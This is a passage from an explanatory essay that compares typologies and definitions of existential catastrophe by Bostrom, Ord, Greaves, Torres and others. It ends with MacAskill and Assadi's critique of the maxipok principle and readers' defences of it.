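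| a mature civilization with good prospects dies out early | subsequent ruination | extinction |

Recurrent collapse no longer has an obvious place. Ruination disappears as a class, and its cases fall under whichever class fits their final state. Dropping ruination makes little practical difference, because Bostrom included it only for completeness.

The pleasant plateau, where humanity lives comfortably but never reaches technological maturity, matters more. Bostrom can classify it without deciding how good it is, because humanity never matures. Ord has to judge whether a comfortable world that achieves a small part of what was possible is "terrible". Someone who rejects the goal of technological maturity may prefer Ord's scheme because it does not define every permanent halt in progress as a catastrophe. But "dystopia" is a misleading name for a world whose inhabitants are content, and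 readers who expect misery could overlook the kind that people desire.

Ord's classes are also easier to explain to people outside the field. The Convergence Analysis forum post on the meaning of existential risk uses them to introduce the different types. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord called extinction the most "graspable" form, then described survivors in a ruined environment as another way humanity could lose its future.

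### What "potential" can mean

Ord's definition, like Bostrom's, needs an account of potential. Greaves examines three, in the paper that *The Monist* published in 2024.

Humanity's potential might be defined as the value of the best future that is still possible. Under this definition, almost nothing destroys it. The best future remains possible under a regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling. Strictly speaking, it remains possible even after extinction, because an extremely unlikely quantum fluctuation could reassemble humanity atom by atom.

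Potential might instead mean the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. Greaves objects that a permanent dictatorship is a catastrophe because nobody expects humanity to act well under it. If the dictators are part of humanity, the best course of action includes their stepping down, so a tyranny could leave humanity's potential intact under this definition. So could Bostrom's wrecked ecosystem, if its inhabitants could repair it but never will.

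The remaining option is to treat potential as expected value, without assuming that people will behave well. Greaves prefers this option and concludes that writers might as well define existential catastrophe by expected value and drop "potential" from the official definition. Under this definition, the wrecked ecosystem is an existential catastrophe if people are very unlikely to repair it, even if they could.

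Greaves makes the 2015 definition more precise. One change concerns what to measure. The value at stake is what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly, so the happiness of distant aliens does not enter into the calculation. An event *C* is then an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X]),

where *X* is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity and α is a large fraction such as 0.9 or 0.5.

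The other change concerns the meaning of "given". In Greaves's example, only a dictatorship's inner circle knows that it is unshakeable. Suppose that everyone else reasonably thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it can never fall, and that the future is worth 2 if it can never fall and 50 if it can. The expected value is 40.4. If people then learn that it can never fall, the expected value drops to 2, a fall of 95 per cent. Ordinary conditional probability would therefore make the discovery an existential catastrophe, although it changed only what people knew.

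Greaves avoids this with "counterfactual imaging", an operation from decision theory that includes an event's effects but not what the event would reveal. Finding evidence does not make a regime stronger, so the expected value stays at 40.4 and the discovery does not count as a catastrophe, though the takeover still does.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind. Greaves points out that if physics is deterministic, the most fundamental probability of the actual future is always 1, and no event could change it. Probabilities at a higher level, such as those historians attach to the Cuban Missile Crisis, would avoid this problem, but someone would have to choose the level. Greaves tentatively prefers probabilities based on an evaluator's evidence. But with these, once everybody knows that a catastrophe has occurred, supposing that it occurs no longer lowers the expected value,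 so one has to judge a past event by the evidence available before it happened.

One could define existential catastrophe without probabilities, by the value that an event actually destroys. Helping someone across the road would then be an existential catastrophe if it changed who met whom and this led to a permanent tyranny a century later. Greaves thinks this result is odd, though not clearly wrong.

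Greaves's definition of extinction also changes how one AI case is classified. The definition concerns Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and "sentient", whereas Bostrom required only intelligence. If a machine without consciousness killed everyone, the result would therefore be extinction for Greaves but a flawed realization on the strict reading of Bostrom. Greaves adds that this need not be a catastrophe if the machine went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives.

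### Whether the loss must be permanent

Torres objected that "permanent" excludes damage that is very long but temporary. A definition based on expected value avoids this problem because it makes duration a matter of degree. If every year of a billion-year future is worth the same, damage that destroys the value of 600 million years eliminates 60 per cent of the total. That loss meets the 50 per cent standard for a catastrophe, even though recovery follows.

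Greaves nevertheless restores permanence to the definition because of a different example. In it, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. The loss could be as large as from extinction, but Greaves sees a case for excluding such an event, since in practice researchers are concerned with catastrophes that lower the value of the whole future.

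On one interpretation, a loss is permanent only if the future looks much worse from every later date. Torres's objection then applies again. Once a civilization has recovered from 600 million crippled years, its remaining future is as good as it would have been otherwise, so the loss was not permanent. To count such a disaster as an existential catastrophe, one must either drop the permanence requirement, and so count the sadist's brief horror too, or specify how long a loss must last. Greaves presents the choice as a trade-off between a definition that applies widely and one that directs attention to realistic dangers.

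### Torres's replacement typology

The three axes that Torres proposed in 2015 make a grid of twelve cells. A harm is personal, local or global; generational or transgenerational; and endurable or not. The six-to-ten-year volcanic winter after the Toba supereruption was global, generational and endurable. The disappearance of the Maldives under a rising sea is local but transgenerational. The germline mutation that had no place on Bostrom's grid fits Torres's as a personal, transgenerational and endurable harm.

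Torres also returned "terminal" to its dictionary meaning. People could survive a "terminal" event on Bostrom and Cirkovic's grid, but for Torres something is terminal only if it ends whatever it affects. Torres dropped "imperceptible" as a separate category because an imperceptible harm is also endurable.

The existential risks fall into two cells of Torres's grid. Simulation shutdown, engineered pandemics, all-out nuclear war and physics disasters are global, transgenerational and terminal. Permanent world tyranny and a severe decline in human cognitive abilities are global, transgenerational and endurable, and only the worst harms in that cell are existential. The grid therefore separates extinction from survival but does not distinguish the ways survivors can lose their prospects, so stagnation and flawed realization share a cell.

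The extra axis solves the problem that genocide posed for Bostrom. Torres does not discuss the case, but a genocide that wiped out a people would be classed as local, terminal and transgenerational, which reflects both the limited number of victims at the time and the descendants who were never born. Torres's classification handles global harms less well. It counts every risk of global scope as a global catastrophic risk and no longer has a column for trivial harms, so a mild cold that infected the whole world would count as one.

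Despite these efforts, the term "global catastrophic risk" remains vague. Some writers set the threshold at the death of a tenth of the world's population, while others refer only to serious damage to human well-being. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 paper, finds no single precise definition.

### Three waves, and classification by weakness

In their history, Beard and Torres distinguish three waves of research by their definitions, values, methods and classifications. The waves overlap, and many researchers have worked in more than one.

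The transhumanist wave began with Bostrom's 2002 paper, which sorted outcomes by what happens to humanity's potential. But researchers divided their work by cause. For example, Bostrom and Cirkovic's book has sections on nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts. The longtermist wave grew out of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find out how to do the most good. This wave introduced expected value, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord used to define existential catastrophe.

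Some longtermists concentrated on "s-risks", risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Beard and Torres suggest that a stable, mature civilization spread across the universe would appear to be an OK outcome for Bostrom even if it contained far more suffering than well-being. This seems unfair to the 2013 scheme, which would almost certainly class such a civilization as a flawed realization. But the scheme also puts a galaxy of unconscious machines in that class, and many people would think that outcome much less bad.

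The most recent work came from researchers in disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. They doubt that global disasters usually have one main cause, and many of them do not share the aim of maximizing future value. The philosopher and lawyer Karin Kuhlemann, for example, calls asteroids, pandemics and AI "sexy" risks because they strike suddenly, belong to clear disciplines and flatter human ingenuity. Her "unsexy" risks, such as soil erosion, overfishing and overpopulation, build up slowly and fall under no particular discipline. Kuhlemann thinks extinction would be bad mainly because it would harm the people alive at the time. On this view, the difference in badness between extinction and a lesser disaster is far smaller than Bostrom supposes.

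Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, criticize Bostrom's grid directly. It puts every existential risk in a single box, and inside that box there is little to tell one risk from another, because the grid records only scope and severity. The four classes of 2013 would not satisfy them either, since those also sort by outcome. They borrow a formula from disaster studies:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

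A supervolcano is a hazard, dependence on harvests is a vulnerability, and dimmed sunlight around the world is the exposure that connects them. With invented figures, a hazard of 0.1, a vulnerability of 0.5 and an exposure of 0.4 multiply to give a risk of 2 per cent. Halving the exposure, perhaps by growing food without sunlight, reduces the risk to 1 per cent without changing the hazard.

Liu and colleagues then sort vulnerabilities and exposures by whether they come from human nature or humanity's place in the universe, a failure to act, badly designed action, or deliberate choice. They warn that defeating a few famous hazards could create a false sense of security. History partly supports them, since weakened societies have collapsed after small shocks. But people elsewhere survived those collapses, so history does not show that a chain of small shocks could end humanity.

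Beard and Torres describe several related schemes. A Cambridge group led by the philosopher of science Shahar Avin breaks a global catastrophe into a critical system that fails, such as the food supply; a mechanism that spreads the failure, such as soot in the air; and a human failure to prevent or limit it. Cotton-Barratt and two co-authors instead sort possible defences into preventing disasters, responding to them early, and ensuring that some people survive the worst.

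Bostrom himself returned to causes. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he classified the ways in which an invention could devastate a civilization with weak policing and weak global governance:

- It makes mass destruction too easy for individuals or small groups, as "very easy nukes" would.
- It gives powerful states a strong reason to attack first.
- It rewards a very large number of people for doing slight damage that adds up to devastation.
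- It carries a hidden danger, so that its discoverers cause a disaster by accident.

Devastation in this sense need not be existential, because the survivors might recover.

The categories in these schemes overlap, unlike Bostrom's 2013 classes. A single nuclear war involves a failed system, a way of spreading and a failure to cope, so the probabilities of those categories cannot be added together as those of extinction and stagnation can. The schemes help identify where to intervene, but using them still requires some account of which outcomes to avoid. Liu and colleagues accept Bostrom's account of the outcomes but object to the narrow range of routes to them that researchers have explored.

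### How sharp the line should be

The newest criticism concerns maxipok, and through it the division of all futures into catastrophes and OK outcomes. It began with Beckstead (2013), who pointed out in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* that many actions could affect humanity's long-term potential and that Bostrom's argument did not favour reducing existential risk over the others. Bostrom answered that the concept is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and conceded that it is less useful if they vary continuously.

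The philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi take up that condition in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, MacAskill had argued for more attention to futures in which humanity survives but life is far less good than it could be. *Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates the problem with a hypothetical choice about world government. Terrorists could soon use biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also entrench some authoritarian control and reduce the value of the future, at all later times, by 5 per cent.

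Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The gain from an action *x* over doing nothing, *b*, is then

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from improving the futures in which no catastrophe occurs. If an unspoiled future is worth 100, the world government adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 by preventing extinction and loses 1 × (95 − 100) = −5 by making the future worse. The net loss is 4, yet maxipok recommends the government. It would be worth having only if it cut the risk by more than five percentage points. The loss does not appear in any of Bostrom's classes, because a future that is 5 per cent worse is still an OK outcome.

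MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons why futures might nevertheless be nearly all or nothing. The first, suggested by Bostrom, is that any civilization that is good enough will gradually find its way to the best kind of society. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or take steps never to learn it. The second is that value may have a ceiling, so that a happy world of a hundred billion people is already close to the best possible. But misery seems to have no corresponding floor. In that case, if the accessible universe contains about 10²² star systems, even a minute chance of filling them with suffering could outweigh everything good, and human survival would look undesirable. The third is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than almost any other, so that only a civilization that found it would achieve much. They remain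 undecided about this third reason.

Their strongest objection applies even if some uses of resources are vastly better than others. Several groups might divide up space, and because a star system may be easy to defend, the first division could last. If 30 per cent of the resources went to people who used them superbly and the rest were wasted, the future would achieve about 30 per cent of its possible value. That future would be neither near-worthless nor near-best, and a small change in the shares would slightly change its value. They also think it reasonably likely that this century will fix some values, institutions or borders more or less permanently, perhaps through AI systems that enforce a constitution indefinitely. They therefore recommend working on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth.

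Readers defended maxipok in comments on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper. One commenter argued that maxipok cannot be true or false because Bostrom called it a rule of thumb. One bad recommendation therefore does not refute it, and the critics would need to show that people would do better by following another rule. The same commenter offered a weaker claim than the one MacAskill and Assadi attack, that most of the things that could predictably and permanently push civilization off its best path would leave it less than a tenth as good. Those would be existential catastrophes, which people following maxipok would already try to prevent.

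This is a good reply if the 5 per cent losses are rare. Neither side has much evidence on whether they are, and divided space is the case most likely to produce medium-sized losses. Another commenter thought that division could favour maxipok. If a vast number of groups shared the universe, their successes and failures would average out, and no one could change the total much except by making sure humanity survived until the division. With only two or three groups, however, a change in one group's share could matter a great deal.

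The most practical defence of the line is that people can agree on it. One commenter observed that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but are much less likely to agree on which values or institutions should last for ever. A rule that requires everyone to compare whole futures invites each country to entrench the future it prefers. This argument supports a line around extinction and unrecoverable collapse, which people of all political views can recognize. It gives less support to the line Bostrom drew in 2013, which also counts flawed realization as an existential catastrophe. Deciding which mature civilizations are dismally flawed requires the kind of agreement about values that, on this defence, is out of reach.
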